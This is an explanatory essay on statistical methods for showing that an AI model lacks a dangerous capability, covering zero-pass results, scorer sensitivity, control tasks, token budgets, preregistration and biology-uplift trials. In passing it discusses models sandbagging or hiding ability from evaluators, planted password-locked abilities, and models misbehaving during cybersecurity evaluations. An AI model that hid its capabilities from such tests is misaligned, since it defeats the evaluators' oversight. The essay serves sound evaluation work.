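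Evaluators should not use Rogan and Gladen's original formula for the margin of error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly even in ordinary use. When the model never passes and the controls produce no false passes, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that 60 failures prove the model can never succeed. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding a few imaginary passes and failures to each count.

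More control runs would narrow the uncertainty. With 120 passes in 200 runs, the method in the fourth row would give about 9%. But it would help more to find out why a test-taker that can do the tasks failed eight of them. If the cause is a broken tool, repairing it raises Se itself.

### A few passes that may all be false

Now suppose the model passes 3 of the 60 attempts, and negative controls show that the scorer wrongly passes 5% of failures. A model with no ability would get three passes on average, so the corrected rate is zero whatever the value of Se:

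*p* = (0.05 + 0.95 − 1) / (Se + 0.95 − 1) = 0

Such a model would get three or more false passes 58% of the time, so the three passes are neither evidence of ability nor good evidence of inability. With sensitivity at 0.6, the upper limit is about 13%, compared with 8.1% after a score of zero, because some of the three passes could be real. The best way to check is to read the three records.

When there are too many passes to read, correcting for false positives may require many negative controls. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to COVID-19, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), the first estimate of the false-positive rate came from 371 samples known to be negative. Three of these (0.8%) had tested positive, but with so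 few samples the true rate could have been about 2%, enough to explain all 50 positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) used a slightly different set of controls and found that the data were compatible with no infections, although some people had clearly been infected. The researchers later increased the number of negative samples to 3,324.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive. Correcting for misclassification reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

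With even fewer controls, the correction can give an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judging model's verdicts on film recommendations using a specificity estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1. At exactly 1, the test passes successes and failures equally often, so its results contain no information.

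Scoring errors also limit claims of very high ability. In a January 2026 note, METR explained why it can't estimate a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 99% of the time. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far less than 1% of them unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero.

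False passes similarly make it harder to show that a model has very low ability. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failures, it has a 95% chance of passing at least one of 300 failed attempts. A model with no ability would therefore rarely get the zero score needed to show that its pass rate is below 1%.

### When attempts are not independent

Sixty attempts could mean one attempt at each of 60 tasks or ten at each of six. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar ones. Sixty failures on six tasks put a much lower upper limit on the success rate for those six tasks than on the rate for similar tasks in general.

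| Claim after ten failures on each of six tasks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| The model's average pass rate on these six tasks | 4.9% |
| Its pass rate on one of them, chosen in advance | 25.9% |
| The share of similar tasks it can do, if it always passes or always fails each one | 39.3% |

In the last row, repeating a task adds no information, so the testers have only six results. Real models usually fall between the extremes. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, results varied more from one question to another but less when a model repeated the same question. On logic questions, results varied less between questions and more between repeated attempts. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for the logic questions, and new questions are more useful for the table problems.

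When every attempt fails, the scores don't vary, so testers can't use them to estimate whether repeated attempts at a task behave independently. Unless other evidence shows that they do, testers should spend their money on more tasks before paying for more repeats.

A single fault can also affect many attempts at once. The correction for an Se of 0.6 assumes that each success independently has a 40% chance of going unrecorded. If there is instead a 40% chance that one configuration error has spoiled the whole session, the probability of a zero is at least 40% however able the model is, and no number of attempts can produce a 95% upper limit. Controls run in the same session as the real tasks can reveal such an error, which controls from the previous week would miss.

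### Controls near the limit of detection

The correction also assumes that Se is the same on the control tasks as on the real ones, which is unlikely if the controls are much shorter. Suppose each tool call has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins the attempt. A ten-call control will avoid such faults 90% of the time, but a 200-call real task will avoid them only 13% of the time. After 60 failures, using Se from the short controls would give an upper limit of 5.4%, when the right figure for the long tasks is 36%.

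Laboratories deal with a similar problem by measuring a detection limit, the lowest concentration of a substance that a test can consistently detect. They first measure blank samples to find the highest reading likely when the substance is absent. They then measure samples known to contain very little of it, because a sample with a lot would show only that the test can detect large amounts. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 measurements of blank sputum and another 120 of sputum with a small added amount of a molecule from a related bacterium.

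AI testers can do the same with a series of increasingly difficult positive controls, the last slightly easier than the real tasks. In this invented example, the real tasks would take a human expert eight hours, and the testers know that the test-taker can do every control.

| Time an expert needs for the control | Recorded passes |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 of 20 |
| 1 hour | 19 of 20 |
| 3 hours | 16 of 20 |
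| 6 hours | 12 of 20 |

The estimate of Se should come from the six-hour controls. Even that estimate is probably too high for eight-hour tasks, so the resulting upper limit on the pass rate will be somewhat too low. The ladder also shows where faults begin to matter. A sudden fall in Se between two rungs would suggest a particular cause, such as a time limit or full memory, while a gradual fall would be more consistent with occasional tool errors.

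Finding a suitable test-taker for the top rungs is hard. If the model under test fails a six-hour control, it may lack the ability, and counting that failure as a missed success would understate Se. It is better to use controls that the same model has already passed in another harness, or a model with a planted ability.

Reusing an estimate of Se from an earlier model relies on the same constancy assumption as a drug trial without a placebo group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the scorer must treat both models' work alike. A program that checks for a secret string may do so, but the whole set-up is much less likely to.

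### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask testers to choose a safety threshold and then try to show that the model's pass rate is below it. Testers start by assuming that the rate is at or above the threshold. They may reject that assumption only if the model passes so rarely that the assumption becomes implausible.

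To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, testers need 59 attempts if the model never passes. They need 93 if the plan allows for one pass and 124 if it allows for two. These figures assume that the test records every success. If it records only 60% of successes (Se = 0.6), testers need 99 attempts with no passes instead of 59.

The smallest plan has low power, meaning that it often fails to support a true claim. A model with a real pass rate of 1% is safely below the threshold, but it has a 45% chance of passing at least once in 59 attempts, which would prevent the testers from making the claim. With the 124-attempt plan, they could make the claim for such a model 87% of the time.

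Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which the testers check the evidence after every attempt. For a threshold of 5% and a suspected true rate of 1%, it could work like this:

1. The testers start with a ratio of 1. It compares how well the two rates explain the results so far.
2. After each failure, they multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.95, which raises it slightly. After each pass, they multiply it by 0.01/0.05, which cuts it to a fifth.
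3. If the ratio reaches 16, they stop and conclude that the rate is below 5%. If it falls to 0.21, they stop and give up the claim.

These stopping points allow about a 5% chance of a false claim and a 20% chance of missing a true one. The testers could stop after 68 straight failures. A pass on the first attempt would also end the test, because the ratio would fall to 0.2. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that the sequential method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

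Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities, that chance is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, which raises the number of straight failures required for each capability from 59 to 104. The paper also covers the Simes correction, which uses the strength of all the results together and can be less strict.

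The testers need neither correction if their only claim is that all ten capabilities are absent, and they make it only when all ten tests support it. If a capability is present, they can make that claim wrongly only if its test misses it, which has at most a 5% chance.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The shortfall would be worse if those evaluations also failed to record some successes.

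### Budget as a dose

More attempts can't make up for a token budget that is too small. If a task needs 30 million tokens, a model that has to stop at 10 million will fail every time, and we learn no more from 600 failures than from 60. The token budget is like the dose in a drug trial, where a null result at a low dose is little evidence about the effect of a higher one.

The best evidence comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites came from these ranges. Performance was reported to be still rising at 100 million tokens, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later found this for only three of the five models it examined on a range called The Last Ones. That range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The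 other two models had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

The effect of a larger budget varies greatly between tests. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget with a much larger one on five other benchmarks, averaging over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
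|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A model's score also depends on how many submissions it can make and what feedback it gets on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Attackers often get such feedback because they can see whether they have broken in. A test that allows only one submission, without feedback, may therefore understate what a model could do for them.

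A token budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks the most capable models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Tasks that would take a human longer also need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

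McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a budget is large enough by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They treat a gain of less than about 0.3 points as a sign that performance is levelling off. The comparison doesn't work for a score of zero. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a graph of completed attacks would have been flat up to that point. Testers who expect a zero should count intermediate steps instead. A model that completes 6 steps with 10 million tokens and 12 with 20 million is still making progress, even though it has completed no attacks.

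A zero score can also be interpreted in terms of cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by Irregular, a security company, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This can't be calculated after a zero, but the upper limit on the pass rate gives a lower limit on the cost per success. UK AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. If 60 such runs fail and Se is 0.6, the true pass rate could be as high as 8.1%, so the testers can rule out only an average cost below about $120 per success, and many attackers could afford much more than that.

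A zero supports a claim about one model version, in one harness, at one budget. Testers could report, for example, that a model passed none of 60 attempts with 10 million tokens each, and that its average pass rate on those tasks under those conditions is probably below 8%. If the number of completed steps was still rising, they should add that a larger budget might produce a success.

The model version matters because developers keep training their models. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network. The following month, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability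 advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

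## A control design for a finding of no dangerous capability

To argue from a score of zero to the absence of a dangerous capability, testers need seven premises. Controls help with the first six.

| Premise | What supports it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks were solvable | The author's solution passes, and so does one by a person who had only the instruction | The person may have known something the model had no way to find out |
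| Tools and budget were adequate | Tool checks, a short control at the start of each attempt, and progress that levels off before the budget runs out | Faults that appear only in long runs, or a larger budget than anyone tried |
| The scorer would have recorded a success | Several different correct solutions all pass | A kind of success that nobody thought of |
| The model tried | It passes easy tasks that look dangerous, and a version without refusal training scores no better | It may consistently imitate a weaker model |
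| Elicitation was strong | The same testers recover an ability planted in another model | A model may hide its own ability better than researchers can hide a planted one |
| Attempts were numerous enough | An upper limit on the pass rate, corrected for the successes that controls show the test misses | One fault may have spoiled every attempt |
| The tasks represent the danger | No control | All of it |

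The argument holds only if all seven premises are true. If testers are 95% sure of each, and the premises fail independently, they can be only about 70% sure of all seven. The other 30% is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a model may lack the capability even if a tool was broken during the test.

Testers gain most by working on the weakest premise. Suppose they are 95% sure of each of six premises and 60% sure that the budget was adequate, which makes them 44% sure of all seven. Becoming certain of one of the six would raise that figure to only 46%, while becoming 90% sure that the budget was adequate would raise it to 66%.

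### The premise that no control supports

Suppose testers replaced their forty hacking tasks with forty hard crossword puzzles, and a model failed them all. Every control could still give the right result, with the correct answers passing, blank grids failing, and the model solving a few easy puzzles. The score of zero would be good evidence that the model can't solve hard crosswords, but it would be no evidence about hacking.

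Controls check whether the score matches what happened on the task. They would give the same results whether the task closely resembled a real attack or barely resembled one, so they can't show whether a result on a practice server would hold on a hospital's network.

A null result can mislead if the test tasks are harder than real attacks, since attackers look for the easiest target. It can also mislead if the model was tested alone, because a model that always gets stuck at the same step may still be very useful to someone who can do that step. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

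A high test score can also overstate how much a model helps people in practice. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to o3 and similar models in a real laboratory. These novices completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

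Evidence about what a test's tasks show about real danger has to come from outside the test, such as from studies of past attacks or the judgement of specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold benefit from AI in a repeat of this trial to go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they did not think the danger would grow in proportion to the score. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's estimates, though closer agreement does not show that the forecasts were right.

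### A protocol for an invented cyber test

In this example, testers want to show that a model passes fewer than 10% of hacking tasks of a certain kind when it has 50 million tokens per attempt. They have sixty tasks, each of which would take an expert about eight hours. They test a version of the model without refusal training, which attempts each task once.

| Control | Number | When | Required result |
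|---|---|---|---|
| The author's solution | 3 runs per task | Before | All 180 pass |
| A solution by someone who had only the instruction | 15 tasks, chosen at random | Before | All 15 pass |
| Wrong submissions: nothing, an invented string, and the author's solution without its decisive step | 3 per task | Before | All 180 fail |
| Ordinary and forbidden calls to each tool | Every tool | Before | Each tool does what its description promises |
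| A model with a planted hacking ability | 40 practice tasks | Before | Testers recover at least 20 of 24 hidden passes |
| Copying a random string with the real tools | Every attempt | At the start | Pass, or the attempt is invalid |
| Easy break-ins that look alarming | 10 | Among the real tasks | At least 8 pass |
| Hard tasks that the model can do | 20 | Among the real tasks | At least 17 pass |
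| Impossible tasks | 10 | Among the real tasks | None pass |

The controls that need no model come first because they are cheap, and there is no point running the model if they fail. Running each solution three times catches most of the unreliable ones, since a solution that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three runs. Fifteen independent solutions are a compromise, because even if all of them pass, as many as 18% of such tasks could have a misleading instruction. Testers should commission sixty if they can afford to.

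The planted ability measures the testers' skill at drawing out what a model can do. The practice model passes 32 of 40 tasks with its password and 8 without it, so there are 24 passes to recover. The same people who will later prepare the model under test should try to recover them, using the same methods.

The twenty hard controls matter most for the final number. Each would take an expert about six hours, and the model has already passed each one five times out of five in its developer's own harness. If it passes 17 of the 20 in this test, the test's sensitivity is probably at least 62%. Combined with sixty failures on the real tasks, this sensitivity puts the true pass rate below 9.6%, allowing for chance in both results. If the set-up is sound and the model does tasks like the hard controls 95% of the time, the chance that it passes fewer than 17 is less than 2%.

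The model receives its forty control tasks mixed in random order with the sixty real ones. A disk may fill up or a service may start refusing connections halfway through the session, and controls run only at the beginning would miss this. Mixing also makes it harder for the model to recognise a control. One person keeps the list of which tasks are controls, and the people who read the records don't see it until they have finished.

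The laboratory trial offers a model for this. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before scoring them, and only two coordinators, who took no part in the scoring, knew which group each participant was in. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers that NIST publishes, with the time stamps registered in advance, so nobody could choose a favorable allocation.

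### Registering the plan and voiding a result

Before the testers get access to the model, they deposit a plan with an outside body. The plan lists every control, with the fault it should expose, its pass mark, and what will happen if it falls short, and gives the testers' prediction for the real tasks. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as also including draft reports of the results. Drafting the report early is a good test of the plan, because the testers soon notice if they can't say what a particular result would mean.

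*PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, describes registered plans as "not carved in stone" and asks evaluators to record and justify each departure. That is sensible for most decisions, but testers should not lower a control's pass mark after seeing its result.

A failed positive control voids the null result. The testers report the test as inconclusive, repair the fault, and run the whole session again. They don't report the null result as weaker evidence, because readers will remember the result and forget the qualification. A genuine success on a real task in that session still counts, because a faulty set-up makes success harder.

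If the model passes an impossible task but no real ones, the negative control has failed, but the score of zero on the real tasks is still valid. The testers still need to find the cause before they believe any pass. If they make the scorer stricter, they must run the correct solutions through it again.

The plan should also limit how many times the testers can repeat a session. A set-up that recorded only 60% of successes would have a 1.6% chance of reaching 17 out of 20 in one session, but nearly a 5% chance of doing so at least once in three. The testers should publish the void sessions too.

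Suppose the model passes only 13 of the 20 hard controls in the first session. The records show that the harness drops its connection after three hours. The testers fix this and start again.

| Item | Registered plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pass rate below 10% on tasks like these | Supported; the upper limit is 8.7% |
| Conditions | One named model version and harness, no refusal training, 50 million tokens per attempt | As planned |
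| Real tasks | 60, one attempt each | 0 passed |
| Correct solutions | All 180 runs and all 15 independent solutions pass | All passed |
| Wrong submissions | All 180 fail | One passed; testers repaired the scorer and reran every solution before the test |
| Tools | Every tool does what its description promises | All did |
| Planted ability | At least 20 of 24 hidden passes recovered | 21 |
| Check at the start of each attempt | Repeat any attempt that fails it | 4 of 100 repeated |
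| Easy break-ins | At least 8 of 10 pass | 10 |
| Hard controls | At least 17 of 20 pass | 13 in session one, which is void; 18 in session two |
| Impossible tasks | None pass | None |
| Progress within tasks | Warn readers if the average rises by over half a step in the second half of the budget | 4.1 steps at 25 million tokens, 4.2 at 50 million |
| Sessions | At most three | Two |
| What the tasks represent | A signed argument by named specialists | Attached; no control tested it |

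The specialists' argument belongs on the same page as the score. Otherwise, readers may think the long list of successful controls supports the whole claim, including its last premise.

### When the positive control is itself dangerous

In a cyber test, the author's solution attacks a practice server, and a leak would do limited harm. In biology, the equivalent could be a working method for making a pathogen. Someone would have to write it and show that it works, which might mean making the pathogen. Giving a model a planted ability to design pathogens would create the kind of system the testers fear. So the controls that support solvability, scoring and elicitation may be unavailable in biology, where a mistake would do the most harm.

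One answer is a harmless analogue, a task that needs the same steps but has a safe product. Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their participants made a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells, in this case the gene for a protein that glows green. Staff could test for success openly, and an expert could safely have done every task as a control.

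A safe analogue helps only if performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the similarity between tasks on several dimensions, then checking that scores on the analogue predict scores on similar tasks. Their suggested minimum is an R² of 0.25, which is low for a safety claim because it leaves three quarters of the variation in those scores unexplained. Because nobody runs the dangerous task, predicting performance on it from the similar tasks is always an extrapolation.

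Testers can also divide the dangerous process into steps and test each one separately, so that no single file or person has the whole process. Each step has its own controls, and the model starts each step with the correct results of the earlier ones. If every route to the weapon includes a step that the model completes less than 5% of the time, it will complete the whole process less than 5% of the time, however good it is at the other steps.

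This reasoning fails if there is a way around the hard step, or if a person could do it or pay someone else to. Multiplying the pass rates of the steps also gives only a guess at the rate for the whole process, because the steps may not be independent. Five independent steps with pass rates of 60% would give 8% overall, but if runs that go well at one step tend to go well at the others, the true figure could be anything up to 60%. Testers can still use the pass rate of the weakest step as an upper limit.

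Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register for controls too dangerous to describe in public. Independent reviewers would examine the plan there before anyone collects data. The public report could then give the number of controls, the pass marks, the results and the reviewers' names, without the tasks or solutions. Testers could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who pays them.

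### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

The trial is a good test case for the seven premises because it produced a null result and its report describes in detail how. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was completing three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

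| Premise | Evidence in the trial | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks were solvable | Nine novices completed all three | So few did that a benefit would be hard to see |
| Tools and budget were adequate | An equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts | More might have finished with more time |
| The scorer would have recorded a success | Instruments and DNA sequencing measured the samples, and staff didn't know which group they came from | Pass-or-fail scoring hides partial progress |
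| The model tried | The models' safety classifiers were off | The models could still refuse or give poor answers |
| Elicitation was strong | Four hours of training in using AI | 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image |
| Attempts were numerous enough | 153 people | A 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds |
| The tasks represent the danger | The same kinds of laboratory work | Participants didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps together |

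The trial had two arms, and the most useful addition would have been a third that received help known to work, such as a patient human tutor. If the tutored novices had also completed the sequence only 6% of the time, the trial would have failed in the FDA's sense, because it could not detect even good help. If 40% of them had completed it, the null result for AI would be much more convincing.

The trial's own results give some evidence that it could detect benefits from AI. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone who enrolled, because AI may have affected who stayed. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. It is therefore fairer to conclude that AI helped modestly with parts of the work than that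 it did nothing.

Before the trial, the researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, and outside forecasters expected 12.0%. Only 6.6% did, which left too few successes to compare. An unexpectedly low result in the comparison group is a warning of a problem with the trial, just as an odd cure rate for a known antibiotic would be.

Allowing for chance, people with AI could have been up to 2.62 times as likely to finish as people without it. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, but it can't rule out a doubling. It also tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

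### Null findings in two system cards

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. The judgement rests largely on only a few specialists, who worked with the model and found its strategic advice and original ideas lacking. These specialists were, in effect, the scorer.

Testers could add controls to a panel's review of a model's proposals by mixing in some by leading researchers and others that sound expert but contain a fatal flaw. All the proposals would address a harmless problem of similar difficulty. If the panel can't tell the researchers' proposals from the flawed ones without knowing who wrote them, its low opinion of the model's proposals is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

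One of Anthropic's automated tests asked the model to work out and design RNA sequences. People did the same task in two or three hours, so at least their level of performance is achievable. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The assumption that this budget was large enough is weak, because models have improved on other difficult tests when given five or ten million tokens. Running the task again at several budgets would be an easy check.

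Testers need to try several effort settings, because the highest does not always give the best score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at maximum effort, but Anthropic corrected this to "high effort".

OpenAI had a better control for refusals when it compared GPT-6 Astra with a version without refusal training on three biology tests. The comparison made refusals an unlikely reason for missing the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were reachable. The tests involve predicting laboratory results, and even a perfect method might fall short if the original measurements were noisy. Repeating the measurements and comparing them with the first set would show how high a score is possible.

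Confidence in a finding can also fall without any change in a score. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### What current guidance asks for

Current guidance covers many of the same faults, but mostly recommends that evaluators look for them rather than run a test with a known answer. Under OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, evaluators should state their claim, describe the harness and budget, and report how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, they should call the score a lower bound. The playbook does not mention positive or negative controls. An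 evaluator could follow it by reading a sample of records, which would not reveal a tool that falsely reports success.

The international network, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document recommends small debugging runs before the full test, checking automated scorers against human judgement, and comparing results with published scores. Comparing results with published scores serves as a positive control, although the document does not call it one.

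That control is weaker than it sounds because the International Network suggests making the comparison on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. Suppose a model's published score is 80%, but a server fault has cut its true accuracy to 50%. On five questions, it would still get at least three right half the time, and most testers would not find that odd. A few hundred questions would expose the fault.

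The document also leaves out agentic tests, where controls matter most. It refers readers to other work on those tests, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which does include checks for reference solutions and the scores of trivial test-takers.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is closer to laboratory practice. It calls for a baseline, a pilot study, and a search for "egregious failures" to fix before the main experiment. As with METR's spurious bottlenecks, these failures can be fixed only if someone notices them.

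In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of its guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to run a control. In November, NIST requested comments on a further draft, on how much AI systems help people, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February. That draft is the natural place to ask for a third arm in trials like the one on novices.

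The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the firmest requirement. According to the International Network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Controls help to establish internal validity, which means that the result reflects what happened in the test and not a fault in the method. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, which covers much of the seventh premise. A developer could meet the internal validity requirement with either a table of controls or a few paragraphs of assurance, so the requirement would be much stronger if regulators accepted only the table.

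### Absence, cost and leaks

A test can support a claim that a capability is absent if the claim specifies a number, a budget and a harness. Regulators accept claims of this kind about drugs every year. Some people object that no test can ever show absence, but that is true only of the claim that a model can't do something under any conditions, or of a result quoted without its conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set beforehand. They also recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

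Another objection is cost. UK AISI paid about $10 per run for runs of up to 50 million tokens. At that rate, the hundred attempts in the invented test would cost about $1,000, including $400 for the forty control tasks. People's time would cost far more. Experts would need around 120 hours to produce the fifteen independent solutions, and preparing the model with the planted ability could take weeks, though testers can reuse it. By comparison, METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year.

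The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. For a null result, they could reasonably start by running the author's solutions, then test the scorer on correct variants, then add the short check at the start of each attempt. These steps need little or no extra use of the model and catch many of the most common faults. The hard controls should come next, because testers need them to estimate how much the test misses.

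The objection about leaks is more serious. If a hard control gets into a model's training data, the model may submit the answer from memory and pass even though a tool is broken, which would make the test look more sensitive than it is. If impossible tasks leak, a model may learn to recognise them and stop, and a clean result would be only weak evidence about the scorer.

Leaks don't affect the controls that run without a model, such as the author's solution and the empty submission. For the other controls, testers can publish the design but keep the tasks private, and put new secret strings in every copy so that old answers fail. Running tests on a developer's servers exposes the tasks to that developer, so the contract should forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them. OpenAI advises evaluators to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving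 it. Testers should check both the controls and the real tasks this way, and replace any control whose details the model can reproduce.
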